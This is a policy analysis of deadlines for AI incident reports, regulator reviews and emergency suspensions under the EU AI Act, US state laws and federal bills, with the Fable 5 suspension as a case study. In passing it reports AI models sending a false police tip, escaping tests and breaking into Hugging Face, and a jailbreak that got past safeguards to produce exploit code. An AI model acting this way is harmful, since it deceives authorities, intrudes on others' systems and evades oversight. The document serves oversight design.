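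Anthropic was slower in another case it disclosed. One of its models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay of roughly two months, most of which passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. A 72-hour limit from discovery would probably have brought the notice forward by several days, while better monitoring could have prevented most of the delay.

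### How short the first limit should be

New York kept its 72-hour limit, although Governor Kathy Hochul's initial proposals would have lengthened it to 15 days and industry groups pushed hard for such changes, according to eWeek's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* presents the shorter limit as an advantage over California's law. Federal drafts have shortened their limit from 15 days in an earlier proposal to 72 hours in the FRONTIER Act, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong.

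Twelve days matter if a danger is spreading. An authority that is notified on day 3 can ask other developers whether their models have the same flaw, or press for a restriction in time to prevent harm. Moran describes his bill as an early-warning mechanism, according to PYMNTS. Its seven-day deadline seems slow for that purpose, although the bill would require faster reports in urgent cases.

The main objection to early notification is that early reports are often wrong. A false alarm might take up an afternoon of officials' time, but a falsely reassuring report is worse because officials may set the case aside. OpenAI's monitoring at first rated some cases in which its agents had reached outside services too low, and a report to an authority at that stage could have repeated the mistake. A first notice should therefore describe what happened and leave the rating for later. California and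 New York make this harder by asking the developer to explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, so officials should accept "not yet known" as an answer.

Reports also take time from the few engineers who understand the fault, usually while they are trying to fix it. This is a good argument against demanding a root-cause analysis within 72 hours, but a weak one against a four-sentence notice, which a duty officer could write without the engineers' help.

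The time limit should also depend on the number of reports. The state laws cover a handful of companies and very severe events, so officials could read every early notice even if half were mistaken. Article 73 will cover a much larger range of products, from hiring software to medical devices. A fifteen-day limit is easier to defend there, because officials could miss urgent reports among many half-checked ones.

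Companies also worry about how others will use their reports. Hoefer notes that a candid report can show a plaintiff or prosecutor what the company knew and when. Samwald and colleagues state that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal doubts whether this will hold in practice. Moran's bill goes much further. Courts couldn't admit the report as evidence against the developer that filed it, and governments couldn't use it to regulate or penalise that developer, except to enforce the reporting duty or to deal with a risk to national security or public safety. Injured people could still sue, but they would have to prove their case from other evidence. This would make it harder for them to win, which seems justified only if companies report earlier and more frankly in return.

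California's 15-day deadline will be hard to justify after 1 January 2027. A company covered by both state laws will have to describe the same event to New York within 72 hours, and it could send California a copy with almost no extra work. A sensible common rule would require notice within 24 hours when people are still in danger and within 72 hours otherwise. It would also require companies to correct the first notice and give them a simple way to withdraw it.

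Shorter time limits won't help with incidents that nobody notices. Reports in California and New York include the date of the incident, and reports under Moran's bill would include the date of discovery. A report with both dates would show the authority how long each incident had gone unnoticed, which was 54 days in the Medicare case.

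## Setting time limits for a regulator's review

Once a report reaches an authority, officials have to find out whether the system is dangerous and decide what to do about it. EU law gives them seven days to take first measures and six months to settle a dispute between countries, but sets no time limit for the evaluation in between. In the United States, people disagree most about what should happen when a review runs out of time.

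### The first seven days

When a developer reports a serious incident under Article 73 of the AI Act, the national market surveillance authority must take "appropriate measures" within seven days of receiving the report. In the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the Act, the article refers to the EU's general market surveillance rules for these measures, which let an authority ban a product that presents a serious risk, or order its withdrawal or recall.

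The developer may send an incomplete report first, and the seven days apparently start when that report arrives. An official may therefore have only a few sentences to work from. That is enough to justify a warning to users or a temporary restriction, but seldom enough to decide whether the developer should be allowed to sell the product.

The word "appropriate" also allows an authority to do very little. An authority that writes to the developer on day 6 to ask for logs could argue that it has complied, and Article 73 doesn't specify what happens if an authority does nothing. Authorities would do better to treat day 7 as the deadline for deciding whether people can safely keep using the system during the investigation.

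### A national case from start to finish

The next steps come from Articles 79 and 81. The 2026 amendment, as published on EUR-Lex, changed neither. Article 79 applies when an authority has good reason to think that an AI system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. It doesn't apply to products such as medical devices if their own laws provide an equivalent procedure, so the hospital's dosing assistant might fall under a different procedure.

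Suppose instead that a hiring tool marks down women who have taken maternity leave. The developer built it on another company's model, so the national authority keeps the case. The days below are invented, but the time limits come from Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act.

| Day | Step | Time limit in the Act |
|---|---|---|
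| 0 | The developer's incident report reaches the authority | |
| 7 | The authority tells employers to stop automatic rejections | 7 days from the report |
| 70 | The authority completes its evaluation, finds a breach and orders a correction | None |
| 91 | The developer's time to correct the tool ends | 15 working days at most |
| 95 | The authority bans the tool in its own country and notifies the Commission and the other member states | No fixed number of days |
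| About 186 | Last day for another country to object | 3 months from the notification |
| About 277 | The Commission decides whether the ban was justified | 6 months from the notification |

The case takes nine months, and it could take much longer, because the Act sets no time limit on the authority's evaluation of the tool.

The developer's 15 working days are short by comparison. Its engineers could correct a faulty setting in that time but probably couldn't retrain a model and test the result, so complying with the order will often mean switching off a feature or withdrawing the product. This is reasonable if the authority established the facts during its evaluation, but it gives the developer a strong reason to argue during the evaluation instead of afterwards.

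The Commission's six months also start with the notification, according to the European Commission's *Article 81*. If another country objects on the last possible day, the Commission has only three months left to consult and decide whether the ban is justified. If it is, every member state must restrict the tool. If not, the country that imposed the ban must lift it. When the authority says the developer has broken one of the Act's prohibitions, such as the one on manipulative systems, other countries have only 30 days to object and the Commission has 60 days to decide.

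Article 82 covers systems that meet every requirement of the Act but are still dangerous. The national authority sets the developer's deadline. The Commission must review the national measure but has no deadline for finishing. These cases may well need more time, since the authority can't simply point to a broken rule. But the developer, and the people using the system in other countries, could wait indefinitely to learn whether the restriction is valid.

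### When the AI Office takes the case

When an incident report goes to the AI Office instead of a national authority, the seven-day limit for taking measures still applies.

A much longer limit applies if a national authority raises the same problem. The authority can ask the AI Office to look into a system that the Office supervises, giving the facts and its reasons. The AI Office then has four months to say whether it will use its powers and, if not, why. After that, it must keep the national authority informed about major developments, but it has no deadline for finishing.

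The same dangerous product could have a limit of seven days or four months, depending on who tells the AI Office about it. An authority with an urgent case should check whether the developer must file an incident report, because that report would start the shorter limit.

A third limit applies when a national authority can't finish an investigation because it lacks information about the model a product is built on. The AI Office must then hand over any information it considers relevant within 30 days of the request. The authority first has to show that it has made every appropriate effort to get the information itself, which could easily take longer than 30 days.

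### General-purpose models

The Act has almost no fixed time limits for the European Commission's dealings with the makers of general-purpose models. The Commission filled a few of these gaps with the implementing regulation it adopted in July 2026.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The scientific panel sends a qualified alert (Article 90) | None for the Commission's response |
| The Commission asks the developer for information (Article 91) | The Commission sets one in each request |
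| The Commission asks for access to the model in order to evaluate it (Article 92) | The Commission sets one in each decision |
| The Commission asks for safeguards, a restriction or a withdrawal (Article 93) | None |
| The developer answers preliminary findings before a possible fine | At least 21 days |
| The Commission imposes a fine | 5 years from the end of the conduct, but most steps in the investigation restart the period, up to 10 years in all |

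An alert from the panel is the closest thing in EU law to an expert raising the alarm. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The Commission has to inform the AI Board, which represents the member states, before using its powers in response to an alert. But Article 90 sets no deadline for the Commission to answer the panel. A simple improvement would be to require the Commission to tell the panel within, say, two weeks whether the AI Office is taking up the matter.

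Each of the later steps can begin with a "structured dialogue", a conversation with the developer that has no time limit either. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office evaluates a model, after consulting the Board, if the developer's information is insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk. Systemic risks are the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most advanced models. A cautious office could therefore hold three dialogues before asking for any change: one before requesting information, one before asking for access to the model, and one after testing it. The dialogues are optional, so the AI Office can skip them when a case is urgent.

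When the Commission seeks access to a model, the implementing regulation requires it to state the time limit, technical means and conditions. The developer must provide access "without undue delay" and within that limit. Access can include the model's weights and everything the company's own employees can see, and the developer must not slow the evaluation with technical restrictions. Without this last rule, a developer could grant access on the first day but allow so few requests per hour that the tests took months.

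Setting each limit case by case lets a regulator allow for differences between requests. A company might need two days to provide one existing document and several weeks to provide access to the weights, since it has to protect them from theft. But companies can't prepare for a limit they don't know, and outsiders can't tell whether a case is late. The Commission could publish its usual periods for common requests and depart from them when it has a reason.

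### Fourteen days or twenty-one

The only firm time limit is the minimum a developer gets to answer preliminary findings, the document in which the Commission sets out what it thinks the developer did wrong before it decides on a fine. The draft regulation allowed at least 14 days, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. The final version allows at least 21 days, and the Commission may ignore anything that arrives after the deadline.

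Three weeks is a fairly short time for the company to answer the Commission, because the answer can run to 50 pages plus annexes of evidence, and the company's lawyers will need engineers to explain what a model did months earlier. A rushed answer would also hurt the Commission, which could base a fine on a mistake that the company had no time to point out.

Giving the company an extra week to respond delays the outcome. At the peak rate estimated for Grok's non-consensual images, another seven days would mean about 1.1 million more images. But this harm occurs only if the model runs without restrictions while the company's lawyers prepare the response. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, so it can protect people and still give the company a proper hearing.

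### The AI Office's first requests

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that month. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August. That is consistent with Borak (2026), who reported the requests on the 26th in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Mondaq gives 29 August, and may have taken that date from a message that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, posted on LinkedIn that weekend.

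The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Virkkunen told TVN24, in *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, that about ten companies with the most advanced models had to answer questions about safety, and about 20 about copyright and training data. The safety questions covered testing by outside experts and monitoring after release.

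Mätzler notes that the AI Office called each letter a "simple request for information". The name is confusing because a company can decline a simple request about an AI *system*, though any answer it gives must be accurate. These letters concerned *models*, and Article 91 requires the developer to answer.

On the Friday before 9 November, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents in which their models had escaped from tests, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe. By 9 November the companies had answered and the AI Office was analysing the replies. Virkkunen said the companies had been filing reports, but that these didn't give an overall picture and that the Commission had learned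 of some cases from the press.

The Commission may open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, which cites Bloomberg. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in mid-July. If the Commission opens a case in December, about five months will have passed since the break-in, including more than two between the first questions and the November follow-up.

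The Commission had no enforcement powers in July, which explains part of the delay, and its spokesman said in September that it was in close contact with both companies, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). Staffing may also have contributed. The AI Office has more than 140 employees, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Virkkunen told TVN24 that advanced models are getting harder to evaluate and that the work takes expertise and time.

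No rule required the AI Office to ask about the July incidents by a particular date. It first sent general questions to many companies and later sent specific ones to OpenAI and Anthropic. When an incident is already known, the regulator should ask the specific questions first. A company should be able to answer "How many systems did your model enter, and are any of them in Europe?" within days, even if the answer is "not yet known".

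### Ofcom and Grok

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, moved faster in January 2026, when people were using Grok on the social network X to make sexualised images of real people. It contacted X urgently, gave the company days to explain itself and carried out what it called an expedited assessment of the evidence. It opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act that month.

Ofcom could move this fast because in the first assessment it only had to decide whether there was enough evidence to investigate. It left the question of whether X had broken the law to the slower formal stage, in which it must gather evidence and hear from the company before reaching a final decision.

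The AI Office could copy this split without any new law. It can already set a reply period of a few days in an information request, and it could promise to decide within a week of the reply whether to go further. But opening a case quickly doesn't protect users by itself. A system that produces harmful images every hour can keep producing them during a formal investigation unless its use is also restricted.

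### What happens when time runs out

If officials haven't decided by the end of a review's time limit, the default at expiry can take one of three forms:

- The system stays available, because nobody has restricted it.
- A temporary restriction lapses and the system comes back.
- A temporary restriction stands until someone makes a decision.

If a restriction lapses by default on day 30, the developer gains by answering questions slowly. If it stays in place by default, officials have little reason to hurry, and a company with a harmless product keeps losing customers.

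EU law already uses the third option in one place. Under Article 79 of the AI Act, a national ban counts as justified if no country objects within three months. This is fair to the public because an authority has already evaluated the system and found a breach, and the developer has missed its chance to correct it. The Act doesn't say what happens if another country objects and the Commission then misses its six-month deadline. Presumably the ban stands, since the country has to lift it only after the Commission finds it unjustified.

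For general-purpose models, the EU has ended up with the first option, because the Commission's review has no deadline and the model stays on the market until somebody orders otherwise.

Whether a regulator should restrict a system when its review misses the deadline depends on what share of the systems still under review are dangerous, and on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose that withdrawing a safe system for a week does 1 unit of harm to its users and leaving a dangerous one available for a week does 20. Restriction is the better default if more than 1 in 21 (about 5%) of the systems still under review are dangerous. If hospitals depend on the system and losing it does 5 units of harm, the threshold rises to 20%. These numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to estimate, but the example shows why a single default for every kind of system is a poor idea.

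### Thirty days in the United States

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued in June 2026, tells a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework for reviewing new models. Developers could volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before release. The government had originally wanted 90 days and the industry reportedly wanted 14, according to SC Media. These reviews would take place before customers have the models, so they aren't escalated safety reviews, but they involve the same choice of length and default.

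The security specialists SC Media interviewed disagreed about whether 30 days is enough. Klaas Meinke of Hadrian thought it was, because the risks fall into known categories and are fairly straightforward to test for once a framework exists. Diana Kelley of Noma Security thought a review before release could only be one checkpoint, since the risks change when customers connect a model to their data and to programs that can act for it. Both may be right. Testers can run prepared tests on a fixed schedule, but an escalated review usually starts with a fault that nobody prepared for, and its length is harder to predict.

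De Mooy (2026), an AI governance consultant, argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that a model should be released when the time for its review runs out. She accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable, but objects to leaving the review to officials' discretion. The order allows "up to thirty days", but the staged, two-week release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 showed that nobody had defined when the period starts, what justifies more time or what happens at the end. In August the White House said it would keep the framework secret.

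De Mooy wants a maximum review period, with release as the default. If the government still thinks a model is too dangerous, it would have to name a legal power that allows the restriction and give its reasons. Every review would end in one of five outcomes: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a delay of fixed length to gather more evidence, or restriction under a named power.

Her strongest evidence is the shutdown of Anthropic's models in June, which lasted 19 days. Customers found out without warning that the government could switch off a product they relied on, and there were no published criteria or process for getting it back. If release had been the default, officials would at least have had to justify every extension. The rule would also protect a small developer that can't afford to wait, or one that has annoyed the administration.

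### The safety case against release at expiry

A rule that releases models by default after 30 days of review would release the ones that the reviewers understand least. Waiting doesn't make a model safer, and reviewers probably finish the easy cases early, so those still open on day 30 are likely to include the strangest and most dangerous models.

The developer also controls much of the pace, because it provides the access and the documents and knows the date on which it wins by default. De Mooy's rule needs a companion rule that the review period starts only when the reviewers have working access and stops if the developer withholds something. The period should probably also stop when several companies submit models in the same week, unless the government hires enough reviewers for its busiest month.

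Letting a company release a system when the time limit expires is much riskier if the company can't undo the release. If reviewers find a severe fault afterwards, the company can switch off a chatbot that runs on its own servers, but it can't take back published model weights.

De Mooy would answer that the government can still restrict a dangerous model if it has the legal power. But she also points out that the order itself does not authorize the government to force companies to hand over their models. For some dangers there may be no suitable law, and the government would then have to either allow the release or stretch a law that Congress wrote for something else. Critics think it stretched a law in roughly this way in June.

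A limited release is a better default than full release or a complete block. On day 30 the developer could offer the model on its own servers to existing customers, with monitoring and its strictest safeguards, but could not publish the weights. Officials would have to decide on any wider release by a later date. For a system already in use, the equivalent is to keep the most dangerous feature switched off and let everything else run. If reviewers have reproduced a fault that could kill someone, the restriction should stand until a named official lifts it, and that official should have to review the case every week.

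### Whether deadlines lead to worse decisions

Drug regulation offers the best-known test of whether deadlines harm the quality of a review. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and in return the agency has aimed to act on most applications by a set date. The target was six months for priority drugs and twelve months, later cut to ten, for ordinary ones. A drug isn't approved automatically if the FDA misses the target, and the agency can meet the target by refusing approval.

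In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that after the FDA's review deadlines were introduced, approvals of new drugs bunched in the weeks just before the deadline. They then compared drugs approved in the last two months before their deadline with drugs approved at other times. They counted how many the companies later had to withdraw for safety reasons, how many later received the FDA's most serious type of warning, and how many came off the market in at least one form, such as a particular tablet.

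| Later problem | Odds for drugs approved near the deadline, compared with other drugs | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 times as high | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| Most serious warning | 4.4 times as high | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| At least one form discontinued | 3.3 times as high | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The intervals are very wide because few drugs are ever withdrawn, so moving a handful of drugs from one group to the other could change the result a lot. FDA staff raised this objection in the same journal, replying that the data contained errors and that their own analysis found no reliable link. Carpenter's team corrected its data but stood by its conclusion. The ratios in the table are from the original paper, so they are best read as a sign of the direction of the effect, not its size. A 2012 study by Carpenter and other colleagues again found approvals bunching before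 the deadline and more safety problems among those drugs.

Even with perfect data, the comparison couldn't establish the cause. Reviewers may take longest over drugs that worry them, so the drugs approved just before the deadline could have been riskier from the start. In that case the deadline didn't make the decisions worse, though it may have ended reviews before reviewers resolved their doubts.

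If the effect is real, it is a problem for designers of AI reviews, because the FDA's deadlines already had a cautious default. A drug stayed off the market until the agency approved it, yet reviewers under pressure still seem to have approved some drugs too readily. A cautious default doesn't help if officials clear a risky system just before the deadline to avoid missing it.

AI reviews have an advantage over the single large decision in the FDA study, because an authority can set a deadline for a smaller decision, such as whether to restrict a feature for now, and leave the final judgement until the evidence is in. The Commission's implementing regulation also lets it reopen a closed case if the information was incomplete or misleading, or if the model's risks change significantly. That makes a hasty closure less harmful, provided that somebody notices it.

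Authorities could look for such closures with little extra work, since they already record when each decision was due and when it was made. Once a year, they could have different staff review a sample of the cases closed in the last few days before a deadline. If those cases contain more mistakes than the rest, the limit is too short or the office is too small.

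## Acting before the review is finished

An official who suspects a serious danger can use the evidence available to order a temporary restriction, then finish the review while the restriction is in force. Most of the difficulty is in deciding how much evidence the first order needs, how much of the system it should cover and when it should end.

Like a developer, an authority needs less evidence to restrict a system for a few days than to withdraw it permanently, because it can soon reverse a mistake. This lower standard only makes sense if someone returns to the case. A temporary order with no end date or named reviewer can last for months because nobody has a reason to reopen the case.

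In the hospital example, an order that switches off the dosing feature on day 1 should also name the engineer in charge of the fuller review and set the next decision for day 4.

### The Fable 5 suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Three days after the release, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both, according to Kahn (2026), *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

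| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. Eastern time | The directive reaches Anthropic |
| 12 June, 9:59 p.m. | Fable 5 stops answering Willison's automated test requests |
| 26 June | The government approves the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns for users worldwide |

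The directive covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

The letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company later learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to make the model identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

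*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government publicly argued that hostile actors could get past the safeguards in the same way. Officials had some reason for alarm. Anthropic had earlier called Mythos too dangerous for broad release, and Fable 5 was essentially Mythos with filters added. If researchers had beaten the filters within three days of release, nobody could be sure how much further an attacker would get. Bove also cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, so a softer approach may have failed.

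Anthropic accepted that the bypass worked but denied that it mattered. The flaws the model found were minor and already known, and the company said on the first evening that other public models could find them too. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic added that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. It argued that no developer can make a model immune to every jailbreak, so applying the government's standard to all companies would "essentially halt" new releases.

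The company also objected to the process. It wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but under a statute with clear rules and a technical basis. Amodei repeated this position in November, when he proposed independent safety testing and government authority to block models that fail, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

Anthropic's technical argument seems strong, although it ran those comparisons itself. But on the evening of 12 June, officials had a report of a working bypass, and the developer had a strong incentive to play it down. A short suspension was defensible on that evidence, but an eighteen-day one is harder to defend, because the main question was whether other public models could do the same thing, and government testers could probably have answered it within a few days.

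Some observers suspected another motive. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in March after a dispute about military uses of its models. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, wrote that he couldn't tell whether the order was aimed at Anthropic or came from extreme caution about national security. Officials could have eased some of this suspicion with a written account of the danger, even one that left out the secret parts.

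### An order that fitted the danger badly

The directive restricted access by nationality, but the danger came from what the model would do for anyone who knew the bypass. An American criminal would have kept access if Anthropic had been able to apply the order as written. The order also covered foreign employees, who may have included some of the engineers needed to repair the safeguards. A phone call to Anthropic before the letter went out would probably have revealed that the company couldn't separate its users by nationality.

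Suspending Mythos 5 also harmed security, because partners were using the model to find and fix flaws in their software. The government let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies regain access first, but that took two weeks.

Officials could have tried a narrower order, asking Anthropic to block nearly all requests about cybersecurity and leave everything else running. Anthropic's classifiers, small AI systems that check requests and answers, already block many harmless cybersecurity requests as a safety margin. Testers would first have had to check that the bypass didn't also defeat the wider block, and a full suspension might have been justified for the day or two that took.

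The eventual fix was of this narrower kind. Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says stops the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model, but the classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, according to Anthropic.

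Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- earlier access to new models and their safeguards before release;
- quick warnings about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- staff and computing power for joint research;
- work on a voluntary security standard for the industry.

The first two commitments bear directly on what went wrong. Computing power for government research doesn't make Fable 5 safer, though it may be useful for other reasons. The government published no criteria for lifting the order, so outsiders can't tell which commitments it required and which Anthropic offered. An official who can switch off a company's main product without saying what would restore it can ask for almost anything in return. The order should therefore state, on the day it takes effect, the conditions for lifting it.

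Anthropic and its partners drafted their jailbreak severity scale only after the suspension, so on 12 June the two sides had no shared way to describe how bad the bypass was.

### Interim measures in the EU

Article 5(3) of the regulation that the European Commission adopted in July 2026 lets the Commission order interim measures against the developer of a general-purpose model, including keeping the model off the market. It can do so only if the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act covers, and if it has made a prima facie finding of a breach, meaning that the evidence points to a breach unless the developer can rebut it.

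The second condition could matter a lot, because the Commission can't use this power just because a model is dangerous. It will usually be able to point to a breach for the most advanced models, since the Act requires their developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a serious jailbreak suggests that they haven't. A less advanced model could be dangerous without any obvious breach, because the Act doesn't put this duty on its developer.

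Article 5(3) sets no maximum length for an order and no date for reviewing it. The EU's Digital Services Act, which gives the Commission a similar power over very large online platforms, requires each interim order to run for a specified period that the Commission can renew. The same requirement would have improved the AI regulation. The Article 5(3) power also applies only "before opening proceedings", so it is unclear whether the Commission could make its first interim order once a formal case is under way.

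CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, objected to the draft in April. It argued that the AI Act and the EU's market surveillance rules allow such orders against AI systems but not against general-purpose models, and that an implementing regulation can't go further than the law it implements. It also warned that an order against one model could affect many products built on it, and might be unworkable for open-source models.

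The Commission kept the power to issue interim orders in the final text. Article 93 of the Act already lets it ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, so an interim order imposes the same kind of measure earlier and on less evidence. But the objection has some force. The Commission adopted the regulation under two provisions of the Act that let it set procedures for evaluating models and fining their developers, and neither provision mentions ordering a model off the market. A developer could raise this in court in the middle of an emergency. EU lawmakers could remove the doubt by writing the power into the Act itself.

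CCIA Europe's other complaint was that the developer gets no hearing. It asked for the safeguards in Article 18(3) of the Market Surveillance Regulation and for evidence of a "direct and immediate" risk. The final text includes neither. Even Article 18(3), which normally gives a company at least ten working days to respond, lets an authority issue an urgent order first if it hears the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly reviews the order.

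This would suit AI well. The Commission could follow it voluntarily by calling the developer before signing an order and inviting written comments within, say, three days. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives it a legal reason to do so, since people have a right to be heard before an authority takes an individual measure that would harm them. A developer can also challenge an order in the EU's General Court and ask for it to be suspended, but the order stays in force unless the judges agree.

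### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

Several bills in Congress would give American officials a specific emergency power in place of improvised export controls. The most detailed is the July text of the House's FRONTIER Act, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk of a catastrophe on the scale used in the state laws (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage).

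| | EU interim measure | FRONTIER Act, provisional order | FRONTIER Act, final order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who orders it | European Commission | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Commerce |
| Evidence | Prima facie breach and an urgent risk of serious damage | Preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk | Written finding with facts and reasons |
| Maximum length | None stated | 45 days | 90 days, renewable on a new finding |
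| Hearing | None stated | Before the order, unless the danger is too urgent; the developer can then seek a fast hearing | The developer must first have had the chance to seek one on the provisional order |
| Courts | EU courts | Federal district court in Washington, then the appeals court | Same |

At the hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. The developer wouldn't have to prove that its model is safe. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the July bill with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican.

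The time limits put most of the pressure on the government. A final order is possible only while a provisional order is in force, and only after the Secretary has ruled on any request for a hearing. If that ruling takes more than 45 days, the provisional order lapses, and the Secretary can't issue another one on the same facts. This stops officials from extending a weak case indefinitely, but it could also let a dangerous model return to the market because a hearing ran late. A developer with a bad case might therefore gain by complicating the hearing.

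An order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary would have to lift it once the developer met them. The developer could also apply to have it lifted and would get an answer within 14 days. An order could apply only to particular users, purposes or channels of access, so it could restrict just cybersecurity requests, for example. It would normally extend to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on the model's outputs, so a company couldn't avoid it by releasing a slightly changed copy under a new name.

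The Secretary, a political appointee, has the final say. The Secretary must consult the new Under Secretary for AI Security but doesn't need that official's agreement, and can issue a provisional order without a technical assessment. This is reasonable for the first few days of an emergency, but 45 days seems long for an order that no technical expert has to support. Requiring an assessment within a week would fix this without slowing the first response.

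If the July text had been in force on 12 June, the Secretary would have had to give Anthropic the preliminary basis for the order and explain in writing why there was no time for notice. Congress would have received a copy by 15 June. If Anthropic had applied on 12 June to have the order lifted, it would have had an answer by 29 June, one day before the government actually lifted the controls. The order could have lasted until 27 July. So the bill might not have shortened the suspension, but Anthropic would have known from the start what it had to fix.

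The Secretary would also have struggled to show a catastrophic risk. The bill covers help with cyber weapons only if that help "is not publicly available", and Anthropic said that many other models gave the same help. But Anthropic couldn't have used those models to claim the bill's separate exclusion for publicly accessible information, which requires a source "other than a foundation model".

The bill also might not have prevented the June directive. It would allow a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through an emergency order, but an administration could argue that an export control rests on different grounds, such as keeping technology from foreign rivals. Lawmakers who want to prevent a repeat should probably address export controls by name.

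### The newer bills

Trahan revised her bill in November, and Obernolte is not formally on the new version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two rival bills and finds that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would let the Secretary of Commerce order a halt to models that pose a "serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). That danger standard sounds broader than the FRONTIER Act's catastrophic risk standard and might cover a fault that could kill ten people. The emergency power would take effect almost as soon as the bill became law, while most of the other measures would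 take 18 months to start. The sponsors promise due process, but their announcement doesn't give a maximum length for an order or a route of appeal.

The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, which could improve emergency orders more than any rule on evidence. In June, the government apparently relied on someone else's report. An evaluator with access to the model could test a reported bypass the same day and compare the results with those of other models.

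Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so officials would need fewer emergency orders for new models. They would still need one when a fault appears in a model they have already approved. In those cases, it matters how fast the regulator can suspend an approval, how long the suspension lasts and who hears the developer's appeal. Hashim and colleagues' comparison doesn't cover these points.

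A fourth bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would instead give the power to Homeland Security, which could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A company that defied an emergency order could pay $20 million a day. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, which is a long time if the department relies on that report to learn of an emergency. The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and might not have covered that breach, which began inside a test.

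If Congress passed more than one of these powers, it would have to reconcile them. The July FRONTIER Act would reserve emergency orders for the Secretary of Commerce, so a shutdown order from Homeland Security could lead to a court dispute over which department had authority. California's current law avoids this conflict because it doesn't give any official an emergency power over models.

None of these bills is law. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any that don't pass before the current Congress ends in early January. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

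### A rule for deciding when to restrict

Emergency laws define who may act and on what grounds, but an official who has the power still has to decide whether to use it. A simple rule compares the expected harm with the cost of stopping:

**Restrict while p × H > C**

Here p is the probability that the system is dangerous, H is the harm it would do each day if it were dangerous and stayed in use, and C is the loss from suspending it for a day. C counts in full even if the system is dangerous, because customers lose access either way.

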